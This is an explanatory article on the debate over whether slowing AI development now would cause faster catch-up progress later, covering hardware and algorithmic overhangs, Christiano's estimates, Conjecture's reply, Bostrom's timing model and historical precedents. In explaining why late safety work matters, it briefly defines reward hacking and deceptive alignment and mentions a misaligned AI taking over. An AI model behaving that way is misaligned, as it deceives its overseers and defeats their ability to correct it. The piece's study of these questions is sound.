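# The "too clever by half" objection to the claim that slowing AI now would speed it up later

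## What is being argued, and what is the objection?

The "too clever by half" objection is a reply to one argument against slowing down artificial intelligence. The people who make that argument think advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they oppose slowing it because they expect a slowdown now to bring faster and more dangerous progress later. Critics answer that nobody should drop a plausible course of action because of a clever story about its side effects, unless there is a good deal of evidence for the story. AI has made people care about this kind of dispute lately, but people have long predicted that proposed restrictions, such as those on rents, drugs or fishing, would backfire.

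### The case for slowing, and the catch-up argument against it

The ordinary case for slowing a dangerous technology is that making it safe takes time, and harm follows if the dangerous version arrives before the safety work is ready. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) applies this argument to AI. It says that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. Handing the safety research to AI systems would help, but it still matters how long those systems get. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, complains that opponents of restraint often skip this step. Some of them admit that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down a lot. If they still rule out slowing down, they are accepting human extinction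 in those scenarios.

Slowing a technology is also a fairly normal thing to do. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that seem to her to have real economic value and that people have held back over safety or ethics: nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, a lot of medical research. By her account the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. (That example cuts both ways. Societies can evidently hold a valuable technology back for decades, and people may die because they did.)

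A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction, mild or drastic, in the speed of AI progress. A *pause* is a slowdown that stops some kind of work for a time. Grace's examples of slowdowns include a general fall in funding, a shift of people and money away from the riskiest projects, and a halt to certain kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would make AI advance faster later. AI capabilities depend on several inputs, such as computer chips, research ideas and money. A slowdown limits what developers do with these inputs, but the inputs keep accumulating. When the slowdown ends, developers can use all that has accumulated at once, and capabilities climb faster than they otherwise would have. Safety researchers then get less time with each new level of AI before the next one arrives, and everybody else gets less time to adjust.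 Researchers may also learn most from the last and most powerful systems before the really dangerous ones, in which case the time gained now is less useful than the time lost later. On this view, somebody who fears AI should want it to advance steadily and should oppose the slowdown.

Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), has made a version of this claim about RLHF, a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He thought that if safety-minded people avoided working on RLHF, they would be "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". Conjecture, an AI safety company, quotes the passage as an example of a dangerous argument and replies that there is no clear line between using up the hidden potential of existing systems and discovering new capabilities.

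An older version of the claim concerns hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes how some people hoped to keep the smartest AIs so large that they always needed a sizable share of the world's computing power. Then no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of very fast machine minds. The page, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI extinction risk, calls racing ahead for this reason "suicidal" because researchers are so far from knowing how to align such systems. Carlsmith is milder. He lists built-up progress among the ways restraint could do net harm, but he worries more about concentrated power and about ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

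### The terms, with a bag of sweets

Suppose a child eats four sweets a day, and a parent bans sweets from Monday to Friday while the family keeps buying them as usual. The *first-order effect*, meaning the direct and intended result, is that twenty sweets go uneaten. A *second-order effect* is an indirect one, caused by someone's response to the first-order effect. Here, the child eats more on Saturday after five days without sweets. The twenty sweets left in the cupboard are the *overhang*, and eating through them on Saturday is *catch-up*. In the AI case, the overhang is whatever unused potential (chips, algorithms, money) would let capabilities rise quickly once a limit ends.

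If the child eats fourteen sweets on Saturday instead of the usual four, catch-up has cancelled ten of the twenty that the ban saved. This is a *partial offset*. A *reversal* is a second-order effect larger than the first-order one, so that the ban does the opposite of what the parent intended. Here that would take more than twenty extra sweets on Saturday, and the cupboard doesn't hold that many. An overhang that builds up at the ordinary rate can at most restore the total to what it would have been without the ban. Exceeding that total would take something else, such as the child acquiring a lasting taste for bingeing.

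The ban could also fail in another way. Eating twenty-four sweets in one sitting may make the child sick even if the weekly total is no higher than before. Most versions of the catch-up argument are of this sort. They can hold even if dangerous AI arrives no earlier than it would have, as long as the abruptness does more harm than the delay does good. Suppose a slowdown sets AI developers back a year now, and they make up six months of it later. Measured by the calendar, this is a partial offset, and dangerous AI still arrives six months late. But if a month near the end is worth two months now for safety, the slowdown only breaks even, and if it is worth three, the slowdown has done harm. Two people can therefore expect the same amount of catch-up and still disagree about whether it amounts to a reversal.

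The *default* is the course one takes unless somebody gives a good enough argument against it. In most households, the ban on sweets would be the default. The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply evidence, and it falls on whoever wants to depart from the default. So an uncle who claims that the ban will only make the child eat more has to provide evidence, and the parent can go ahead without refuting him first. With AI, people disagree about which course is the default.

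Writers use the word "overhang" for different things. Christiano meant a gap between what AI systems can do and what people believe they can do. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, writes of overhangs that the models' own progress causes and that the leading labs would like time to reduce. A slowdown shrinks the overhang in Thompson's sense, but creates it in the sense that matters for the catch-up argument.

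### "Too clever by half"

"Too clever by half" is a British idiom for a person or plan whose ingenuity has started to work against it; "by half" is an old way of saying "by a great deal". In a well-known use from 1961, Lord Salisbury criticised Iain Macleod, the minister in charge of Britain's colonies, as too clever by half. People who say it of an argument mean that its cleverness is a warning sign. Every step looks all right, but the conclusion is that one should do the reverse of the obvious thing, and a sensible listener suspects a mistake without being able to point to it. A newer word for much the same complaint is *galaxy-brained*, which describes an argument so elaborate that it reaches a conclusion common sense would reject.

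"Too clever by half" covers a family of objections to the catch-up argument, not one particular person's objection. Katja Grace (2026) expresses a similar attitude in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She describes great concern about over-regulating AI as the "sophisticated and worldly position", and thinks it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. But that is a judgement about the stakes, and someone could share it without objecting to clever arguments as such.

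Someone who calls the catch-up argument too clever by half could mean any of four things.

People who raise this objection could mean that second-order effects are usually smaller than first-order ones. Bans on sweets, for example, mostly do reduce the eating of sweets. This is a generalisation about the world that a good enough record of past policies could refute, and it doesn't depend on how complicated anyone's reasoning is. The prediction that a child denied sweets will gorge on Saturday takes a single step, and if it turns out wrong, that will be because the effect was small.

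Or they could mean that long arguments are less reliable than they seem. A reader who accepts each step tends to end up about as sure of the conclusion as of each step, and should be less sure. This could be true even if second-order effects were enormous, because people could still be bad at predicting them. This point also doesn't particularly favor a slowdown, since the argument that AI is dangerous can have many steps too.

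A different claim is that an untested argument should not override a robustly good action, meaning one that looks good on many different assumptions. Grace's position in 2022 was close to this. Her first-pass answer to whether anyone should try to slow some AI research was a strong "probably", and she thought the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone dismissed it. One can accept this rule and still believe that indirect effects are on average as large as direct ones, as long as nobody can predict their direction. But the rule applies here only if slowing AI *is* robustly good, which many people deny. The objections Grace had heard include losing an arms race to less careful countries and leaving the matter to ignorant regulators.

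The remaining claim is that such arguments attract people who already want the conclusion. Grace lists several possible motives within the AI safety community. Its members are friends with people who build AI. Some hope to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, some find the intellectual project irresistible, and some hate to look like Luddites. An argument that the safest thing is to let AI development continue would suit all of them. But people with a motive are sometimes right, so these motives show at most that the argument's popularity among them is weak evidence for it. The same suspicion applies to those who favor slowing down. Thompson allows that the AI companies' wish to go slower may be sincere, but points out that it would also be strategically useful to them.

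These claims are easier to tell apart when the clever argument favours slowing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is the same prediction the catch-up argument makes, slower now and faster later, but Rao uses it as a reason to go slowly. John Thornhill's column for The Straits Times, *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), argues the reverse, that haste without stronger safeguards risks a disaster, followed by a public backlash and excessive regulation. Anyone who distrusts the catch-up argument because indirect effects are usually small should distrust both of these arguments too. Someone who objects only that the catch-up argument suits its audience need not, at least until they have checked who welcomes these two.

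Opponents of a pause disagree even about the direction of the indirect effect. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress now depends on investors' momentum, which would be very hard to restart, and that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Grace thinks the risk of never restarting is low, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. A pause can't be followed by both a burst of progress and a long slump, so for any given pause, at least one of these two predictions must be wrong. Each sounds reasonable on its own, which is some reason to be cautious about both.

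### From 2022 to 2026

In her essay of 22 December 2022, Grace described something close to a taboo among people who feared extinction from AI. They would discuss how not to speed AI up, but mostly dismissed the thought of actively slowing it down. The reasons against slowing that she had collected already included a form of the catch-up argument, the idea that faster progress now might force slower progress later.

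The question entered public debate in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading labs signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in TIME reported a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects. The proposed pause was easy to attack with the catch-up argument because it was short and would have let chip-making and most research continue.

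By the summer of 2026 a slowdown was usually called "pacing", which the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, explained as slowing progress toward the full automation of AI research. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that other researchers backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down deliberately. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though more cautiously.

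Amodei still did not support a pause. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it can be built safely. Catch-up is not one of them, so even completely refuting the catch-up argument would not refute those reasons.

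## How could slowing AI now make it faster later?

Most people who make the catch-up argument want what their opponents want, which is a long time between the first AI systems that can help researchers understand the danger and the first systems that are dangerous. They doubt that a slowdown now would lengthen that time. One reason Grace had heard for letting AI move quickly was that safety work probably goes best just before somebody builds the risky system. In that case, a slowdown is a bad trade if AI progress later speeds up to make up for the delay, because researchers gain a month now but lose part of a later month that would have been far more useful.

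### Why a late month might be worth several early ones

The failures that safety researchers fear most hardly exist in weak systems. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Researchers can reason about deceptive alignment without a system capable of it, but they need one to observe it. This is why Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems much closer to posing a risk.

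Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, expected technical work on the risks to increase radically once AI systems became risky, and thought politicians respond mostly to what AI can already do. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful systems is worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years before, and he expected several more doublings. After three more, one day would be worth eight days in 2023.

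If AI systems are doing much of the safety research by then, Christiano thinks the effects cancel out, because their labour would make later time more productive but also make it harder to regain any of that time.

Nobody has measured any of this, and the factor of two is an admitted guess. Christiano mentions the objection that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would do it even if the danger were less concrete. He doubts this because the amount and quality of that research seem to him to have risen as AI improved. A more awkward problem is that an extra month later only helps if the people who control the powerful systems spend it on safety. If they would spend it racing each other, an extra month now, while people are calmer, might be more useful.

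### How the lost ground comes back

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought it dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anybody to defend a plain six-month pause, partly because of the overhang in chips. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size but leave chip factories alone, and the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years. If the ban ends after four years, a lab can spend the same amount as on its last big run and get four times the computing power. It can then skip the intermediate models, each of which would have been a chance to find out what goes wrong while the stakes were lower.

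Money can pile up in the same way as chips, and this is the version Christiano cares about most. When people underestimate what AI can do, they invest too little in it, and when they find out, they invest a great deal at once. He expected this abrupt change if safety-minded people avoided RLHF. He was defending his own work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which critics said had hastened the danger by making AI more useful. He would much rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a lab that has spent $1 billion can perhaps find ten times as much for the next run, while a lab that has spent $10 billion will have a much harder time finding $100 billion.

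People on both sides have used ChatGPT as an example. One commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that its release had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of investment, and blamed RLHF for most of that. Christiano attributed the uproar to a large gap between what people thought language models could do and what they could do. He argued that this gap would have closed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. If he is right, holding ChatGPT back would have delayed the rush of investment by months without making it smaller.

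His image for this is "dry tinder". He applied it to language-model agents, which are programs such as AutoGPT that string together many calls to a language model to carry out a longer task. In 2023 companies were spending billions on bigger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, then a little extra money could suddenly make AI much more capable. Better to burn the tinder early, when the models underneath are weak. (Christiano also thought agents unusually safe, since they work in steps that a person can read, so he had a separate reason to be relaxed about them.)

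Algorithmic progress is harder to track than chips, which a regulator can at least roughly count, because nobody can count the ideas that researchers have tried only on small models. During a cap on large runs, these ideas would accumulate, and nobody would know their combined effect until somebody trained a large model with all of them. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, giving overhangs in both chips and algorithms as a main reason for his scepticism about slowing AI. His worry was slightly different from the usual one. He was concerned that a misaligned AI could more easily take over if it appeared when chips were plentiful and methods were efficient, however quickly it had been developed.

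The remaining mechanism is that a pause now can use up a developer's lead, even if no potential builds up in the meantime. A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can stop for six months without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But it can do this only once. If it stops now to study systems that aren't very dangerous, it will have no lead left when it reaches one that is. In the 2023 debate, people who took this seriously favoured a "surgical" pause, as late as possible and just short of the length of the lead. They acknowledged that nobody may be able to tell when dangerous AI is close, or how long the lead is. A country or an alliance can burn a lead too. Similarly, the public might be less willing to support another pause if an early one looks pointless afterwards.

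All of these arguments can be true together, but they don't support the same conclusion. Chips and algorithms accumulate only if the slowdown doesn't affect them. The argument about money is strongest when people are ignoring a cheap, obvious idea. The argument about leads supports slowing down later, so it is hardly an argument against slowing down.

### A two-year pause, worked through

Suppose AI capability stands at 2 today and rises by 1 a year. Systems become dangerous at 6, and those between 4 and 6 are strong enough to show researchers what the real danger looks like. With no pause, capability reaches 4 in two years and 6 in four, so researchers have two years to learn from such systems before dangerous ones arrive.

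If a two-year pause starts today, capability stays at 2 while potential, the capability that the available chips and ideas would support, keeps growing. When the pause ends, capability climbs by 4 a year until it catches up with potential, and then both rise at the old rate of 1 a year.

If potential grew at full speed during the pause, it stands at 4 when the pause ends. Capability passes 4 half a year later and catches up with potential two months after that, at about 4.7. It then reaches 6 in year 4, exactly when it would have without the pause. But because capability reached 4 half a year late, the informative stretch lasts 1.5 years instead of 2, and the useless stretch before it is six months longer.

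If potential grows at only half speed during the pause, it is at 3 when the pause ends. Capability then rises quickly, as the catch-up argument predicts, but this burst does no harm because capability catches up at about 3.3, before the informative stretch begins. After that, capability rises at the ordinary rate, so the stretch still lasts two years and danger comes in year 5.

| Growth of potential during the pause | Capability reaches 4 | Capability reaches 6 | Informative stretch |
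|---|---|---|---|
| (no pause) | year 2 | year 4 | 2 years |
| half speed | year 3 | year 5 | 2 years |
| nine tenths of full speed | year 2.5 | year 4.2 | 1.7 years |
| full speed | year 2.5 | year 4 | 1.5 years |
| one and a half times full speed | year 2.5 | year 3 | 0.5 years |

People who say that a slowdown "makes AI faster later" could mean any of the last three rows. In the nine-tenths row, dangerous AI arrives later than it would have without the slowdown, but the last stretch is shorter. In the full-speed row, it arrives on the same date, and in the bottom row, it arrives a year early. Most people who make the argument claim only that dangerous AI arrives later and the last stretch is shorter, which is all they need if late time is valuable enough. Critics often respond as if they had claimed that it would arrive early.

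For a pause to make AI arrive earlier, potential must grow faster during the pause than it would have without one. Stored-up chips and ideas can't do that by themselves, just as the child in the sweets example can't eat more than is in the cupboard. The pause would have to make people work harder on the inputs, for example by persuading rival governments that AI is so important that each needs its own crash programme. That could happen, but it is a prediction about politics and has little to do with overhangs.

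It is also a strong assumption that potential keeps growing at its usual speed during the pause. With these numbers, the informative stretch shrinks only if potential grows at more than three quarters of that speed. If a month inside the stretch is worth two outside it, as in Christiano's guess, the pause does more harm than good only if potential grows at more than seven eighths of its usual speed. Even at full speed, a one-year pause would change neither date, because the burst would end before capability reached 4.

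The numbers are invented, and other numbers would move the thresholds. If capability caught up instantly, the two-year pause would not shorten the informative stretch even with potential growing at full speed, because capability would jump to 4 on schedule. The timing of the pause matters more. If the same pause starts when capability is at 4, and potential again grows at full speed, danger arrives half a year late and the informative stretch lasts two and a half years. But capability would stay at 4 for two of those years, then go from 4 to 6 in six months. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much researchers can learn about level 6 by studying level 4.

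### Christiano's half a year

In a comment under Conjecture's post, Christiano called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. He said the open questions were how large the effect is and how much time later on is worth. As an illustration, he thought it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring the end forward by only half a year, which is the number people quote most often. Better-looking AI attracts money and people, but it can't speed up everything else by a whole year, because companies still have to build products and chips, and newcomers still have to learn the field.

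In reverse, this estimate matches the partial offset in the earlier example, where a year's slowdown delays dangerous AI by only six months. But the estimate is about how good AI looks at present, only one of the things that drive progress, so it doesn't apply directly to a government pause on large training runs.

For language-model agents, Christiano gave the same figure with a range. He thought speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. If *c* is the share of the day's change that is later reversed, and *w* is the value of a late day relative to an early one, then slowing down by a day is worth 1 − *cw* early days. With *w* at 2, slowing down gains a full early day if *c* is 0, gains nothing if *c* is 0.5, and loses 0.8 early days if *c* is 0.9.

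In a footnote to the same post, Christiano points out that *c* must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by exactly a day. So if some inputs have a positive *c*, others must have a negative one. He guessed that *c* is above zero for software and for spending on machine learning, and well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing power. On those guesses, a slowdown in chips that delays AI by a day now will eventually delay it by more than a day, since nobody can build factories quickly enough to make up for it. A slowdown that hit every input equally would produce no catch-up. Christiano's reasoning therefore gives grounds to object to slowing down clever tricks with existing models, but hardly any to object to slowing down chips.

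He doesn't himself argue for speed, or claim that nobody who fears AI should want to slow it. In his comment he guessed that faster progress went from good for the world to bad around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He thought that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, the easy gains would have been used up early and the world would have had longer to respond. By 2023, he thought, faster progress was probably harmful, though less so than people assumed. He was ambivalent about many forms of pause, and said he would hesitate to deliberately speed up even agents. He also allowed that he might one day decide the speed of 2023 had been good, if really useful safety work turned out not to start until later.

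### The exchange with Conjecture

Conjecture replied in February 2023, three weeks after the RLHF post. The reply starts from the premise that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10% should regard speeding AI up as obviously bad. Conjecture accepts that some circumstances may require it, but says the case would have to be overwhelming and a plausible story about overhangs isn't enough. It denies that one can use up hidden potential without discovering new capabilities, and it argues that small gains compound. Its graph shows progress as a rising curve, with a second curve slightly above it that reaches the lethal level much sooner.

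Shah was right to object to the graph. If capability grows exponentially at rate *k*, a discovery that multiplies it by *m* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*m*)/*k* years, whether the discovery comes early or late. A discovery worth a month of the whole field's work brings the end only one month closer. Shah calculated that the gap between Conjecture's curves represented a third to a half of all the time left, though it looked small because the curves were low there. Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and that if a discovery attracts $2 billion today and that money grows at 20% a year, it is worth far more than $2 billion ten years later (about $12 billion). Shah asked why anybody should measure this in dollars, and why the same discovery would attract as much money if it came later.

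Pure exponential growth doesn't support Christiano's figure either, because a year's speed-up now would bring the end forward by a full year, with no half-year lost to slower progress later. His figure requires that the easy discoveries run out, or that slower inputs such as chips hold back the faster ones. Conjecture's requires that success attract extra effort that wouldn't otherwise have come. Christiano had heard this claim about momentum and thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it, but he admitted that the issue wasn't straightforward.

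They also disagreed about a real case, *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This makes it better at problems with several steps. Conjecture says a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, knew the trick for years before most researchers did, and that the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano replied that people inside the labs had thought of it many times, that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect. He considered failure to think of something so obvious a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because the field will make up for it almost at once.

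If he is right about chain of thought, keeping quiet about such tricks gains very little. But it can't do much harm either, because there is hardly any delay for the later burst to make up. His argument is strongest for ideas that are important enough to cause a real burst but obscure enough that people could have ignored them for years.

Another commenter in the thread argued that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to use it up anyway and doing so early has no further consequences: no extra investment from people impressed by the results, no new insights from having longer to play with the better systems, and no chance that the overhang was the only thing holding dangerous AI back. Real cases will seldom meet these conditions. Shah objected that an action can have a side effect and still be worth taking if its benefits are larger. The commenter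 then made the weaker claim that the benefit of closing overhangs is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time. Shah, tired of hearing about burdens of proof, wanted an argument for that. His request was reasonable, since neither of them had offered much evidence about the size of either effect.

Conjecture also didn't accept that AI had to develop along its present path. It thought large general-purpose language models were partly a historical accident, made likely by the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that some of the alternatives would have been safer. If that is so, a delay could do more than postpone the same events, because research might take a different direction in the meantime, though that direction could also be worse.

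### Bostrom on when to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar preference for late pauses through a different argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks which launch date would give the people alive today the longest expected lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it arrives and goes well, because medicine would then keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Waiting allows safety research to lower the risk of catastrophe, but 170,000 people die every day in the meantime, before they can benefit from superintelligence.

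In his simplest model with timing, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the bracket comes to 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, an initial risk of 20% gives a wait of about eight months, and an initial risk of 50% gives a little over nine years.

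Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He assumes progress is moderate until someone has a system capable of AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Researchers can then study the system directly and use it to help them, so he assumes a very fast phase of weeks or months, a fairly fast one of about a year, and then diminishing returns. With those assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. In some scenarios it is even better to hurry through the earlier period to reach the fast phase sooner, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

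His equations include no catch-up effect, though his argument resembles the catch-up argument. In his model, the reason to hurry is the deaths, and the value of late time comes from rates of safety progress that he chose because they seemed plausible to him. He discusses overhang only afterwards, as one of fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, he writes, the advances afterwards may be explosive and riskier than steady progress, and the world will have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, which nobody could control. He attaches no probability to any of this. Some supporters of a pause reply that a pause has failed if it lets hardware and algorithms keep improving.

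The model also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom says that this is one perspective among several and that the paper implies no particular policy. He also notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if future generations count too. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

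A more practical difficulty with developing AI quickly now and pausing later is that somebody must then be willing to pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead amounts to a small number of months.

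## Would progress catch up after a pause?

Nobody has ever paused AI development, so nobody has seen what happens when a pause ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 piece by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts (a research group that Grace co-founded), examines what a burst of progress would require. It focuses on the policy he thought most likely to create an overhang, a cap on the amount of computation used to train a model. He argues that such a cap would cause a burst only if it ended suddenly or developers got around it. Capabilities would then also have to return to roughly where they would have been without the cap, rather than growing from where they stopped.

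### Would a lab jump ahead or carry on?

Suppose a lab stops increasing the size of its training runs for two years. When it starts again, it might jump straight to the capabilities it would otherwise have had by then, or it might resume at its old speed and stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere between the two, but says he doesn't know where.

Whether progress would catch up after a pause also affects the argument about burning a lead. A leading lab that can jump back to its old curve causes a burst of progress but regains its lead, while one that has to resume from where it stopped loses its lead without causing a burst. The truth may be in between, so opponents of a pause can worry about both the burst and the lost lead, but the more one matters, the less the other does.

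One test is to ask how good a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018, five years before GPT-4, with as much compute as GPT-4 took. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then progress comes mostly from scale, and a lab with enough cheap chips can skip ahead. If it would have been much worse, then a lot depended on what researchers learned in those five years, some of it by building the intermediate models. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10²⁸ operations to go better for a lab that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he can't say how much better.

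Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and they help with the research itself. A lab that stops improving its models misses these benefits. Frightening new capabilities could slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI, but Stein-Perlman thinks that, on balance, better models speed it up. He therefore considers full catch-up even less realistic.

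The best models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. This is weak evidence that progress would catch up after a pause, because the developers who trail today can learn from those ahead of them, and after a pause that bound everyone, nobody would be ahead.

A pause could end suddenly if a cap expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it out of fear of a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman calls a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. Evasion also gets easier as the world's stock of compute grows, and Carlsmith adds that better algorithms make any compute that escapes a limit more powerful. The fast progress might then come during the pause, from whoever was evading the cap.

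### Has it happened with other technologies?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and concluded that there were none.

Heninger looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, interrupted a technology's progress while one of its important inputs kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 entries, most of which gave cost and production over time. When a graph showed steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend, he checked what had caused the pattern.

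The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the war diverted industry to other things, and then made no significant progress until 1963. In between, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose quickly for two years, didn't quite reach the old trend, and stalled again. Heninger points out that few people spend much money on breaking this record, and that with more at stake somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner. That is a good reason to expect less catch-up after a period of neglect, but it applies less to a legal ban, which would also stop people with plenty of money to spend.

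The graph of optical cable capacity looks most like the prediction, but the pause in it came from the technology itself. The next generation of cable needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators similarly slowed as an old design neared its limits and sped up after a new design arrived.

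Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while other countries kept brewing and industry in general improved. He couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but consumption is a poor measure of how good producers were at making alcohol.

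A reader then suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington naval treaty had stopped the great powers from building new battleship fleets while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty lapsed in 1936, US naval tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, according to one data series. Heninger found what seemed to be an overhang for the US navy, perhaps one for Italy's, and none for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, since they mixed warships with auxiliary ships and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. In any case, the United States was at war and would have built many ships even without the treaty.

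Heninger searched several hundred graphs, but a graph of a technology that nobody interrupted can't show whether progress catches up after a pause. Only about three of the cases he describes had an outside interruption, a full release and an improving input: the cars, the alcohol and the ships. One partly fits the prediction, and the other two lack usable data. The search is therefore good evidence that such pauses are rare, but rather weak evidence about what follows them. Heninger's own conclusion is more modest than his headline "No". He thinks an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed, if the ban ended at all.

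Heninger offers some reasons, which he describes as speculative. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won them still exists when they are due to expire and the industry that opposes them has grown weaker. When they do end, stricter rules than the original ones often replace them. For example, biologists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. Heninger also cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff, which found that about 40% of policies that narrowly won state referendums were still in force a century later. But most of those policies had no end date, whereas a six-month pause with a written end date would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

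His last example is nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope for costs about ten times lower, whereas extending the old trend would predict costs about a million times lower. This is weaker evidence against catch-up than it looks, because the nuclear industry learned to build cheap reactors by building them. When construction slowed, the learning slowed too, so little unused knowledge accumulated for a later catch-up.

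### The 32,000-fold jump

A reader of Heninger's survey objected that AI may be different. Most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, but AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause in frontier AI.

One opponent of a pause estimates that if governments capped the largest training runs for three years, the first big run afterward would be about 32,000 times larger in effect than the last one before the pause. The opponent assumes that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would release three new generations in that time, each four times better than the last, so a given sum would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power. Algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware, so they would contribute at least another factor of 64. The most that anyone would spend on a single run would double each year as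 AI's value became more obvious, adding a factor of 8. Multiplying 64 × 64 × 8 gives about 32,000.

The chip factor is much too high. It is extrapolated from two Nvidia graphics cards, the 3090 from 2020 and the 4090 from 2022. At that pace, three years bring one and a half generations, which gives a factor of 8 even if each generation is four times better and costs no more. The calculation also assumed a new manufacturing process every year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's AI chips reached the 3-nanometre process only with the Rubin generation in 2026. Better designs can make up for some of that, but hardly for a missing factor of 8.

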